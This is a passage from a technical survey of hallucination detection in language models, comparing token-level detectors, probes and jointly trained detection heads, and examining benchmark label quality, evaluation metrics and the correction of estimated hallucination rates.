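The researchers combined the critics' marks in a weighted average, fitting the weights to a small set of solutions with trusted labels. The weights were about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1, 0.09 for QwQ and almost zero for the fourth critic. If only o4-mini marks a token, and does so every time, that token's training target is 0.60. The merged labels had an F1 of 78.2 against the trusted ones, compared with 60.2 for an unweighted average. Merging only GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave a similar F1 of 78.8, but a detector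 trained on o4-mini's labels alone was worse than one trained on merged labels.

Filtering left about 49,000 solutions. It removed those with a wrong final answer but no error that the critics could find, so the detectors never trained on the errors that were hardest to locate.

The test labels came from GPT-5 and o3. In the table, the first number is the token-level F1 on solutions with errors, and the second is the percentage of tokens left unflagged in correct solutions. TokenHD was trained with the weighted loss described earlier.

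| Checker | Math-500 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B, prompt only | 9.86 / 98.94 | 6.46 / 95.84 | 8.42 / 98.37 |
| QwQ-32B, prompt only | 55.05 / 99.78 | 56.18 / 99.31 | 52.53 / 99.61 |
| o4-mini, prompt only | 71.39 / 99.93 | 76.09 / 100.0 | 70.32 / 99.80 |
| TokenHD 0.6B | 63.64 / 94.83 | 64.34 / 89.31 | 64.99 / 93.21 |
| TokenHD 1.7B | 64.39 / 98.06 | 67.02 / 96.41 | 65.63 / 96.68 |
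| TokenHD 4B | 64.61 / 98.10 | 67.32 / 92.66 | 66.95 / 96.54 |
| TokenHD 8B | 64.55 / 98.71 | 68.88 / 95.84 | 68.45 / 97.61 |

The smallest detector located errors better than QwQ, which is about 50 times its size and writes out its reasoning. But on Math-500 it flagged 5.2% of the tokens in correct solutions, or about 20 tokens in a 400-token solution, while QwQ flagged 0.2%. Under the maximum rule, a large share of correct solutions might count as wrong, though the share depends on whether the false flags cluster in a few solutions.

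On Math-500, a larger backbone mainly reduced false alarms. As the backbone grew from 0.6B to 8B parameters, F1 rose by less than a point, while the share of correct tokens flagged fell to 1.3%. On the other two tests in the table, F1 also rose by 3.5 to 4.5 points. Training on the full dataset instead of half of it added little.

Even the models that made the test labels disagreed about which tokens were wrong, so an F1 in the sixties is not as low as it sounds. On Math-500, GPT-5 alone scored 86.7 and o3 alone scored 82.0 against the labels they had produced together. People who reviewed the mathematics and science labels rated them 4.63 out of 5, though another language model helped with the review.

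The researchers also compared TokenHD with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They gave every token the score of its step, and a 72-billion-parameter reward model had an F1 of only 34.6 on Math-500. This test puts any step-level model at a disadvantage, because correctly flagging a long step that contains an error also flags all the correct words in it. ANAH's sentence classifier would have the same problem.

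The 8B detector did worse on text unlike its training data. Its F1 was 41.4 on Math-500 solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 64.6 on those by GPT-4o-mini. It scored 49.4 and 41.3 on two sets of programming problems. Adding code and Gemini's solutions to the training data raised the programming scores to 73.6 and 70.2. The score on Gemini's mathematics rose only to 42.5, possibly because Gemini's errors are harder to locate.

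The best way to combine token scores also depends on the use. For problems that GPT-4o-mini had first got wrong, the researchers generated ten new solutions and used the 8B detector to choose one:

| How they chose | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Most common final answer | 25.8% |
| Lowest mean score | 31.8% |
| Lowest mean over the worst 10% of tokens | 34.3% |
| Lowest minimum score | 35.2% |
| Best possible choice | 56.4% |

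Taking the minimum token score worked best, which is odd because a solution's least suspicious token shouldn't show where it went wrong. One possible reason is that the detector gives higher scores to every token, including the lowest-scoring one, when a solution looks wrong overall. The maximum was not tested.

### A separate checker or a head inside the writer

TokenHD and ANAH's annotators are separate checkers that process text after another model has finished generating it. They work on answers from any model, including those available only through a paid service, but they need their own pass over the text. The alternative is to add a head to the model that generates the answer. That model already computes the hidden states the head uses, so the head can score each token as it is generated with almost no extra computation. This requires access to the generating model's weights.

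A separate checker can do more than read the text once. Furumai and colleagues run an open model over the same answer with and without the retrieved documents, and subtract one hidden state from the other at each token:

Δh_i = h_i(with documents) − h_i(without documents)

They expect the documents to change the state more, or more consistently, at a supported token than at a hallucinated one. A supported token may also depend on the documents indirectly, through an earlier sentence of the answer. The method therefore computes a second vector by subtracting the changes at earlier tokens, weighted by how strongly the current token attends to them. A small network scores the two vectors together.

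On RAGTruth's question-answering data, with Qwen3-8B as the reader, this gave a token-level AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.908 for the best rival. The advantage was less consistent for whole answers. On the same data, average precision, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall, was 0.76 with Qwen, against 0.67 for the best rival. With Llama, it was 0.69 against 0.73. The rivals were trained directly on whole-answer labels. Someone who needs only sentence-level predictions may therefore do just as well by training on sentence labels, which are also cheaper to collect.

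The simplest method that uses the writing model itself is to freeze it and train a probe on its activations. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) trained linear probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. With no reference document to check against, Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the training text by searching the web. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and adding LoRA raised this to 0.90. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the LoRA version found 72% of the invented items.

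Their loss applies the maximum rule during training. If only the last digits of "born in 2002" are wrong, it makes little sense to penalize the probe for a low score on "born". The loss starts with a separate term for each token and gradually shifts to one based on the highest score in each labelled passage. After the shift, one high-scoring token is enough for an invented item, but every token in a correct item has to score low.

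Adding LoRA to the model that generates the text also changes what it generates. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues penalized changes to the model's word probabilities. On Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC rose from 0.854 with a linear probe to 0.894 with LoRA, and was still 0.890 with LoRA and a strong penalty. A judge preferred the strongly penalized model's answers to the original model's 52.8% of the time.

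The internal states of the model that wrote the text could reveal more than the text does, such as uncertainty about a date, but there is little sign of this so far. When Obeso and colleagues ran one model's probe on another model's answers, AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own answers. CH-Wang and colleagues also got similar results across three sizes of Llama 2, even though only the 13B model had written the answers. The main advantage of putting a head inside the model that writes the text therefore seems to be that it needs little extra compute.

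### What classification training does to writing

A model trained only to classify may lose the ability to write. In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with a classification loss alone and asked it to write formatted answers after each epoch. After the 11th epoch, the model produced almost no usable text and wrote strings such as "Pom Pomuppy Pom Pom". The labels in its written answers began to disagree with the classifier's at the start of training.

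If classification training shifts the hidden state by δ, the vocabulary head's score for a token v changes by o_v · δ, where o_v is that token's row of weights. The classification loss doesn't keep these changes small or correct the resulting text. This matters to anyone who wants a quick label for every sentence and a written explanation for some of them, though not for ANAH's classifier, which generates no text.

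Yoon and colleagues' remedy is to keep both heads and train them together. The model reads the prompt, and a small two-layer head computes the label from the hidden state at the prompt's last token. The vocabulary head then writes an explanation followed by a label in words. The training loss is the sum of the two:

L = L_gen + L_cls

L_gen is the usual next-word loss on the explanation and the written label, and L_cls is the cross-entropy of the classification head. The total loss is their sum, so losses of 1.2 and 0.5 on an example give a total of 1.7. Both losses affect the shared LoRA weights.

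The method needs an explanation for every training example, so another language model made up to five attempts to write each one. The researchers kept the first explanation that led to the correct label and dropped the example if none did. This filtering probably removed some of the hardest cases, along with some whose labels were impossible to predict from the text.

They tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B on medical tasks. Two of them predict from hospital notes whether a patient will die within 30 or 90 days. The third is much closer to ANAH's task, because the model has to decide whether a paper's abstract supports a claim. The figures are AUROC:

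| Task | Two heads | Llama with a prompt, vote of 10 | Small network trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death within 30 days | 0.859 | 0.746 | 0.858 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.857 | 0.716 | 0.836 |
| Claim supported by abstract | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.853 |

At least 97% of the written outputs followed the required format, so the remedy preserved the model's ability to write. But the comparison doesn't include Llama with only a classification head, so we can't tell whether training on explanations made the labels better or worse.

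The two heads can also disagree. Cohen's kappa between them, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.87 on the abstracts but only about 0.61 on the hospital notes. The classification head computes its score before the model writes anything, so the explanation can't influence the score and may support a different label. A two-headed annotator could instead copy the evidence first, as ANAH's generative annotator does, and then read its label scores, but writing out the evidence would make it slow.

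### A detection head halfway up the model

In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) instead attached the detection head, a small three-layer network, to a middle layer of the generating model, which left the upper layers free to predict the next word. They trained LoRA weights on the equally weighted sum of the next-word loss and a token-level detection loss. The next-word loss can change every layer, but the detection loss can change only those below its head.

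Their data consists of questions about facts that Wikipedia cited to sources dated after May 23, 2024, so the models in the study couldn't have learned those facts in pretraining. Half the prompts include the passage that contains the answer, and the other half include only similar passages that don't contain it. Four models wrote answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the tokens that the passages didn't support.

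Ridder and colleagues also tried removing the language head and moving the detection head to the last layer. The figures are token-level AUROC, in percent:

| Model | Both heads, detection in the middle | Detection only, in the middle | Detection only, at the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 92.69 | 93.11 | 93.68 |
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 78.34 | 81.50 | 83.51 |

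The larger model lost only 0.4 points by keeping the ability to write, or 1.0 compared with the best detection-only version. The small model lost 3.2 and 5.2 points respectively, perhaps because it has less capacity to share between two tasks. If ANAH's 7B and 20B models behave like the larger model, a second head would reduce their accuracy only slightly. The table doesn't include a version with both heads at the last layer, so it can't show whether the middle is the best place for detection in a model that also writes.

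Joint training also changed the answers themselves. These are the percentages of answers with a hallucination:

| Prompts | Llama 2 7B, original | Llama 2 7B, joint training | Llama 2 7B, text only | Qwen3 4B, original | Qwen3 4B, joint training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 56.98 | 13.29 | 43.83 | 5.57 | 3.59 |
| Passage contains the answer | 43.02 | 15.53 | 60.89 | 8.25 | 5.50 |
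| No passage contains the answer | 70.94 | 11.06 | 26.78 | 2.89 | 1.69 |

Much of Llama's improvement came from learning when to decline. Joint training raised the share of prompts it declined from 23% to 45%, close to the ideal of 50%. Qwen declined 45% before training and rarely hallucinated, so it had far less to gain. Current models probably resemble Qwen more than Llama 2 in this respect.

The "text only" version was fine-tuned on reference answers without the detection loss. It declined to answer 67% of all prompts, and the published rates imply that it declined about 60% of those it could have answered. That is almost the same as its hallucination rate on those prompts, so most of these hallucinations were probably false statements that the passages lacked the answer. The detection labels belong to text that models wrote, so the two versions may also have been trained on different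 answers, and the detection loss may not explain the whole difference between 13% and 44%.

The jointly trained model, RAGognizer, can also check another model's answer if it processes that answer as its own output. Ridder and colleagues compared it with the large version of LettuceDetect, the encoder trained on RAGTruth. Each did better on the dataset it was trained on: RAGognizer led by 93.3 to 61.0 in token-level AUROC on its own data, and LettuceDetect led by 95.6 to 90.3 on RAGTruth's questions. On a third dataset, which neither had trained on, RAGognizer scored 77.0 and LettuceDetect 69.0. The probe of Obeso and colleagues, trained without any reference documents, scored 76.4 on that third dataset, so RAGognizer lost most of the lead it had over the probe on RAGognizer's own data.

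## Testing an annotator against human labels

All the scores for ANAH's annotators are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but those labels contain mistakes, some of which probably come from GPT-4.

### How GPT-4's drafts shaped the labels

GPT-4 drafted ANAH's labels, and 86.97% of the drafts matched the final human labels. Ji and colleagues report agreement of 90.19% for No Hallucination, 83.70% for Contradictory, 75.69% for Unverifiable and only 28.67% for No Fact. They explain that GPT-4 often wrote No Fact for sentences with unclear references or general summaries. The paper doesn't define these per-label figures, and they may not be simple recalls, because weighting them by label frequency in the test set gives 84.0% rather than 86.97%.

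Two published examples show how reviewers changed GPT-4's labels. One answer said that epilepsy and migraines can cause people to hallucinate. GPT-4 accepted the sentence, but the document mentioned epilepsy but not migraines, so a reviewer changed the label to Unverifiable, which was a clear improvement. Another answer said that people who deal with anxiety by "moving against" others may become aggressive and struggle with insecurity. GPT-4 labeled this Unverifiable. A reviewer changed it to No Hallucination, citing a passage that mentions aggression but not insecurity, so GPT-4's label seems at least as good.

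Reviewers can also miss errors. ANAH-v2 says that "humans tend to not change the pre-annotations" to explain why GPT-4's copied passages overlap so much with the final ones, and it prefers to judge annotators by label accuracy. But GPT-4 drafted the labels too, so the same problem affects label accuracy.

We can estimate how much this might flatter GPT-4. Suppose reviewers never spoil a correct draft, but fix only a share f of the wrong ones. If GPT-4's true error rate is e, its measured error rate is

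e × f = 13.0%

If reviewers caught every mistake, GPT-4 was right 87% of the time. If they caught two thirds, its error rate was 19.5%, and 6.5% of the final labels are wrong. Those wrong labels would count as correct answers for GPT-4, while an annotator that made no mistakes would score only 93.5%.

Models that resemble GPT-4 benefit in the same way. An annotator trained on ANAH learns from labels that include GPT-4's uncorrected mistakes, then gets credit for making similar mistakes on the test set. Both of ANAH's trained annotators have this advantage, but the generative one may benefit more because its prompts and training passages also come from the GPT-4 pipeline. If it does, part of its lead over the classifier comes from imitating GPT-4.

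Gu and colleagues tried to avoid the effect by using another model, InternLM2-7B-Chat, to check whether the document supported the passages each annotator extracted. Their final annotator scored 86.36 and GPT-4 scored 84.39. This check works without the human annotations, but it doesn't test the labels, and InternLM2-7B-Chat belongs to the same model family as their annotator.

A better check would be for people to label a few hundred test sentences without seeing a draft. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) has the same weakness. It acknowledges that its labelling form showed the automatic judge's verdict, which pulls people towards that verdict.

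### What different metrics make of the same errors

The choice of metric would matter even if the labels were perfect. An annotator that always answers "No Hallucination" scores 57% on plain accuracy, an advantage that two other metrics remove.

Balanced accuracy is the average recall across the labels. An annotator that always answers No Hallucination has a recall of 1 for that label and 0 for the other three, so its balanced accuracy is 0.25.

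Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that would occur by chance if the annotator and the people used their labels just as often as they do now, but independently of each other:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The 20B classifier gives the No Hallucination label to 67.3% of sentences and people give it to 56.8%, so by chance both would choose it for 38.3%. Adding the other labels makes p_e 0.472. The observed agreement is 0.740, so

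κ = (0.740 − 0.472) / (1 − 0.472) = 0.51

These are the results for both 20B annotators, calculated from the confusion matrices that Ji and colleagues published:

| Metric | Always No Hallucination | Discriminative | Generative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Macro F1 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Balanced accuracy, four labels | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
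| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Balanced accuracy, hallucinated or not | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The generative annotator scores higher on every metric, by 0.07 to 0.18. The two largest gaps are on the metrics that give the rare No Fact label the same weight as the other labels. The last row is the most relevant for someone who only wants to find hallucinations.

For other models, the choice of metric can change which one ranks first. In the study of decision models by Liu and colleagues, pplx and gpt-6-sol tied on balanced accuracy for answers based on supplied documents. But pplx led on macro F1, by 84.6 to 78.9, and the error rates imply that it also led on plain accuracy, by about 87% to 79%. About two thirds of the answers had no hallucination, so pplx's few false alarms raise its accuracy more than its many misses lower it.

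The ranking of gpt-6-luna and clef also depended on the metric. On answers that contradict known facts, gpt-6-luna beat clef on balanced accuracy, 77.8 to 72.1, but lost on macro F1, 68.4 to 74.0.

Kappa has its own weakness, because it depends on how common the labels are. When sentences are labeled only as hallucinated or not, ANAH's classifier has a kappa of 0.54. If it kept the same recall and false-alarm rate on a collection where only 10% of sentences were hallucinated, its kappa would fall to 0.41, while its balanced accuracy would remain 0.76. Kappas from datasets with different hallucination rates are therefore hard to compare.

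### How precise the scores are

A confidence interval shows how much a score could vary with another sample of test sentences. For an accuracy p measured on n sentences, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p (1 − p) / n)

This gives 71.9% to 76.2% for the classifier and 79.1% to 83.0% for the generative annotator. A similar approximation for kappa gives 0.47 to 0.55 for the classifier and 0.62 to 0.69 for the generative annotator.

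The intervals for the rarer labels are much wider. The generative annotator's recall for Contradictory sentences is 55%, with an interval from 48% to 62%. Its recall for No Fact is 36%, with an interval from about 21% to 54%, so the test set provides very little evidence about its performance on that label.

The true intervals are wider, because sentences from the same answer aren't independent. An engineer with the full data could estimate them with the bootstrap, which draws whole answers from the test set at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the score varies.

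When two annotators label the same items, the bootstrap should draw the same items for both and record the difference in their scores. Liu and colleagues did this 2,000 times for each comparison. On document-based answers, pplx scored 0.1 points higher than another decision model, jev, with an interval from −1.4 to 1.6, so either could be better. At detecting violated instructions, pplx led by 9.3 points, with an interval from 7.2 to 11.5. ANAH's published matrices aren't enough for a paired test because they don't show which sentences each annotator got wrong.

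### New topics and new questions

Half of ANAH's test set consists of new questions about topics in the annotator's training data, so the annotator may have already seen the documents.

Because scores were better on familiar topics, Ji and colleagues conclude that future datasets should cover more topics before adding more questions about existing ones. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because even the largest gap between the halves, 3.9 points, has a standard error of about 2.2.

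Accuracy seems to depend more on the kind of topic. One 7B generative annotator was 83.8% accurate on locations, 80.2% on things, 76.6% on people and 73.3% on events. An overall score for new topics therefore depends on which topics the test includes.

Both halves also have much in common with the training data. The same two models wrote the answers, the same process produced the questions, and the same kind of people corrected the same kind of drafts. Testing on either half would therefore not reveal whether an annotator relies on recognizing the weaker model's style.

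Ji and colleagues had their 7B generative annotator label answers from two other models, Qwen-7B and Baichuan2-7B, and checked the labels by hand. The labels were 76.8% and 77.6% accurate, respectively, close to the annotator's usual score. But the sample had only about 100 sentences, so the margin of error is at least 8 points either way. The checkers also appear to have started from the annotator's output, which may have made them too ready to agree with it. Qwen-7B and Baichuan2-7B were similar in size and age to the weaker model in the training data.

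*HalluScoring 2026* (2026), a competition on Arabic question answering, tested entries separately on new questions and on answers from models that didn't appear in the training data. The best AUROC was 0.772 on the new questions and 0.767 on the new models. New models were therefore about as hard as new questions for the best teams, although different teams won the two parts and neither score is high.

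### Transfer to other datasets

Testing on someone else's data is harder to pass by learning the quirks of one dataset. Gu and colleagues tested their annotators on HaluEval and HalluQA, which give each response a single label for whether it contains a hallucination. For each question, the annotator judged one response with a hallucination and one without, so random guessing would be right half the time. Without training on either dataset, the final 7B annotator got these accuracies, in percent:

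| Dataset | Final ANAH-v2 annotator | GPT-4, prompt only | Best earlier method listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval (English) | 81.5 | 65.1 | 80.7 |
| HalluQA (Chinese) | 94.4 | 62.8 | none |

This is good evidence that the annotator learned something general about comparing text with a document. However, the test covers only the two-way decision, so it doesn't measure whether the annotator can tell a contradiction from an unverifiable claim. Some of HaluEval's errors are also artificial, because they come from a model that was prompted to hallucinate. Nobody has reported how the discriminative annotator does on either dataset.

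LLM-AggreFact is a broader test of whether a model can tell if evidence documents support a statement (*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*). It now combines 11 datasets, including summaries, dialogue and answers based on retrieved documents. The leaderboard announcement lists Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B as the best model at the time. That model is a useful comparison for ANAH because it was fine-tuned from InternLM2.5-7B, a close relative of ANAH's starting model.

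LLM-AggreFact is still hard for some newer models. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), jev's AUROC was 0.755 on one of two portions of the benchmark, its lowest score on the study's single-turn hallucination tests. On RAGTruth, its AUROC rose from 0.788 with a general question to 0.880 with one written for the task. Some apparent poor transfer may come from asking a model a question that doesn't suit the task. A classifier with a fixed four-label head can't be adapted this way because it takes no instructions.

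One type of hallucination may also seem easier to detect than another because of the dataset. In one collection that Liu and colleagues used, all six models were 12 to 18 points better at finding fabricated facts than contradicted ones. In another collection with the same two types, neither was consistently easier to find.

Some benchmarks avoid human labelling by inserting errors into correct text. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used models to alter chosen passages, so the location of each error was known exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models at detecting altered facts, reached about 84% accuracy, while most scored between 50% and 70%. Fine-tuning helped models recognize particular patterns of error, but the improvement did not transfer reliably to different data. ANAH's errors occur naturally, so a classifier trained on them does not learn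 the patterns of an error-inserting program, but ANAH's labels are less certain.

### When people check the labels again

Researchers have started to check benchmark labels by examining cases where strong models disagree with them. The largest such study is *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025). It took items from 14 datasets, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact, and first removed about 42% because the statement couldn't be checked. For example, "This is not considered overpopulation" doesn't say what "this" is. After further filtering and balancing, 1,749 items remained.

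Four language models then judged each item and explained their verdicts. At least one model disagreed with the human label on 40% of the items. Three automatic judges removed the cases with poor explanations, which left 344 for people to inspect. Two people read each case, which took about four minutes. They found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous items and 68 cases where the model was wrong. The mislabeled and ambiguous items make up about 16% of the collection.

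The ambiguity had several causes, including incomplete documents and statements that could be read in two ways. In one example, the document called a football team "United" and the statement called it the "Red Devils". Someone who knows that this is Manchester United's nickname would accept the statement, but others would call it unsupported.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of nine models by macro F1:

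| Model | F1 before cleaning | Rank | F1 after cleaning | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |

The fine-tuned checker lost its lead over two larger reasoning models in this table. Some of that change may come from how the study chose which labels to check. People reviewed a label only when at least one of four language models disagreed with it, so they never corrected a wrong label that all four models agreed with. This tends to raise the scores of similar language models. Seo and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving those four models out of the ranking, but other large models often make the same mistakes.

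*Verify with Caution* (2025), an earlier analysis of LLM-AggreFact, acknowledges that it assumed the labels were accurate and largely unambiguous. Newer work has begun to use the cleaned data, including *FaithLens* (2025), which tests its 8-billion-parameter detector on it.

### An adjudication study with newer models

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to recheck two collections of news summaries, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600). Each model had to give a reason and quote the first hallucinated passage it found. If the two models and the original label didn't all agree, two of the researchers judged the case separately and then discussed any disagreement.

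They reviewed all 41 conflicts in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. Before discussion, they agreed with each other on 87.8% and 83% of these. The next table shows how often they sided with the models against the original label:

| Who disagreed with the original label | QAGS-C | SummEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both models | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |
| Only Gemini | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| Only GPT-5 Mini | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |

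In total, they overturned 22 of the 41 disputed labels in QAGS-C, or 9.4% of that dataset. In SummEval, they overturned 78 of 100. The models' measured accuracy rose as a result. On QAGS-C, Gemini's rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. The share of summaries labelled as hallucinated also rose, from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the original annotators had missed hallucinations more often than they had wrongly reported them.

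But the design favored the models. The researchers saw each model's reason and quotation, while the original label came with no explanation. They used their own definitions of hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussion, a vote decided the label, and the two models each had a vote. They also assumed the 194 QAGS-C labels everyone agreed on were correct. These choices could inflate both the number of overturned labels and the models' new scores. Still, an explanation that points to a specific error is easy to check, so persuasion alone seems unlikely to account for all the changes.

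ANAH used the opposite order, with a model labeling first and people second, but the risk is similar because in both cases people decided after seeing a model's answer. A stronger design would hide where each label came from and give every label an explanation of equal quality.

### How much people agree

Agreement between people depends on what they have to decide. In *HalluVerse25*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025) had two native speakers classify errors that GPT-4 had inserted into biographical sentences. Kappa was 0.75 in English, 0.72 in Arabic and 0.81 in Turkish. The annotators saw the original sentence beside the altered one, so they didn't have to search a document for evidence. ANAH's task is harder, so we expect lower agreement on it.

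Agreement is also low when people mark the exact words that are wrong, since one person may mark a noun and another the whole phrase. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead asked people to correct the answers, and treated the deleted words as hallucinated. Four people rewrote each of 150 Chinese answers with the help of Google or GPT-4o. These annotators found more hallucinations than people who had only marked passages, and they agreed more often, with an average agreement of 79.6% per token.

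That figure isn't corrected for chance. If two people each marked a random 15% of tokens, they would agree on 74.5% of all tokens, mostly by leaving the same ones unmarked. A raw agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the marked tokens are.

Seo and colleagues report much lower agreement, 52.4%, between the two people who first inspected each disputed item. This figure covers only the hardest fifth of their collection and includes agreement on whether an item was debatable at all, so it doesn't mean people agree on only half of ordinary sentences.

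### What a score above human agreement can mean

If two people agree on 82% of sentences and a model matches the final labels on 88%, it is tempting to say that the model is better than people. The numbers don't support this. Suppose each person is right with probability a about whether a sentence is hallucinated, and they make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

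agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

With a = 0.9, the two people agree 82% of the time. If discussion then produces correct final labels, each person alone would score 90% against them, which is better than the model's 88%. Their agreement is lower than either person's accuracy because mistakes by either one reduce it.

A fair test would score the model and a person who didn't help make the labels against the same labels. The study of news summaries allows a rough version of this test. The original human labels match the adjudicated QAGS-C labels 90.6% of the time, compared with 90.2% for GPT-5 Mini and 96.2% for Gemini. But the adjudicators saw the models' arguments, which biases the comparison towards the models.

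A very high score can also mean that the annotator is reproducing errors in the labels. If 6.5% of the labels are wrong, as estimated earlier for ANAH, an annotator can score above 93.5% only by repeating some of those errors. It could do this by learning the habits of the people or models that made the labels. On ambiguous sentences, it might learn which reading the reviewers usually preferred, which helps only on that test set.

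Ji and colleagues don't report how often two people independently gave the same ANAH label. The 85% acceptance rate in their final review doesn't measure this agreement, because the reviewers saw the finished annotations. We therefore can't say whether the generative annotator's 81%, or the 89.6% that Gu and colleagues later reached, is above or below human performance.

### Why flagged sentences give the wrong hallucination rate

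Many teams use an annotator to estimate how often a model hallucinates. If they simply count the flagged sentences, the estimate depends on the annotator's errors. People labelled 41% of ANAH's test sentences as hallucinated, while the 20B generative annotator flagged 38% and the classifier flagged 33%.

Let h be the true share of hallucinated sentences. Specificity is the share of other sentences that the annotator correctly leaves unflagged. The annotator flags the hallucinations it finds and also some sentences that are fine:

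flagged rate = recall × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h)

The classifier has a recall of 0.631 and a specificity of 0.889. At a hallucination rate of h = 0.414, it correctly flags 26.1% of all sentences and wrongly flags 6.5%, for a total of 32.6%.

The classifier overestimates the hallucination rate when fewer than about 23% of a model's sentences are hallucinated and underestimates it above that point. For example, if a better model hallucinated in 10% of its sentences, the classifier would flag 16%. It also understates differences between models, so a true difference of 20 points shows up as about 10.

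Two annotators with the same balanced accuracy can give very different estimates of the hallucination rate. In the document-based test by Liu and colleagues, 35% of the answers had a hallucination. The published error rates imply that pplx flagged about 26% of all answers and gpt-6-sol about 52%.

Different versions of one annotator can also disagree. Gu and colleagues measured the hallucination rates of 13 models at each stage of their project. A few of the results, in percent, are:

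| Model and setting | Stage 1 annotator | Stage 2 annotator | Stage 3 annotator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM2-7B, no document | 74.8 | 75.8 | 87.8 |
| DeepSeek 67B, no document | 33.7 | 33.4 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek 67B, with document | 13.4 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| Baichuan2-7B, with document | 52.4 | 53.3 | 43.7 |

The large changes at Stage 3 may not come only from the annotator. For InternLM2-7B without a document, the overall rate rose by 12 points, but the simple average over the eight combinations of language and topic type rose by only 4.4, so the mix of questions probably changed too. Gu and colleagues say the order of the models stayed the same. That is true of the best model in each setting, but with documents, DeepSeek 67B moved from seventh place at Stage 1 to fourth at Stage 3.

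### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation above for h gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way:

h = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the classifier on ANAH's test set, the formula gives (0.326 + 0.889 − 1) / (0.631 + 0.889 − 1), or about 0.41. This matches the true rate, apart from rounding, because recall and specificity were calculated from the same sentences. The formula is useful for a new collection without human labels.

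The denominator, called Youden's J, is 0.52 for the classifier and 0.68 for the generative annotator. Dividing by J also magnifies random errors, by a factor of 1.9 for the classifier and 1.5 for the generative annotator. If J were 0.1, a one-point error in the flagged rate would become a ten-point error in the estimate.

Recall and specificity are estimates too, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the labelled sample. Suppose the classifier flags 16.3% of 1,000 new sentences. The corrected rate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 16%, even if we treat all the sentences as independent.

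With fewer labels, the method can produce impossible rates. The recommender study applied it to a judge whose specificity on one dataset was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### When the correction fails on a new model

The correction assumes that the classifier's recall and specificity stay the same for the new model. This may not hold, because recall depends on which errors a model makes. In ANAH's data, the classifier flags 68% of Unverifiable sentences as some kind of hallucination, but only 50% of Contradictory ones.

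Suppose a new model hallucinates in 30% of its sentences and all the errors are contradictions. The classifier flags 22.9% of the sentences, and the corrected estimate is 22.6%, still far below 30%. If the errors are also subtler than those in ANAH, the estimate will be even lower.

Specificity can change too. Suppose the new model hallucinates in 5% of its sentences and writes so plainly that specificity rises to 0.95. The classifier flags 7.9% of sentences, and the correction, which still uses the old specificity of 0.889, gives an estimated hallucination rate of −6%.

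Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when people take a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another model's. Two judges marked answers to multiple-choice questions from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. In biology, one judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and the other's was 0.18 and 0.53. Using shared error rates on the biology questions produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better. In simulations with J at 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected estimates were further from the truth than the uncorrected counts.

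The remedy is to label some of the new model's sentences. One method that Fiedler recommends starts with the rate that people find in this sample, then adjusts it using the annotator's results on the full collection:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the sample)

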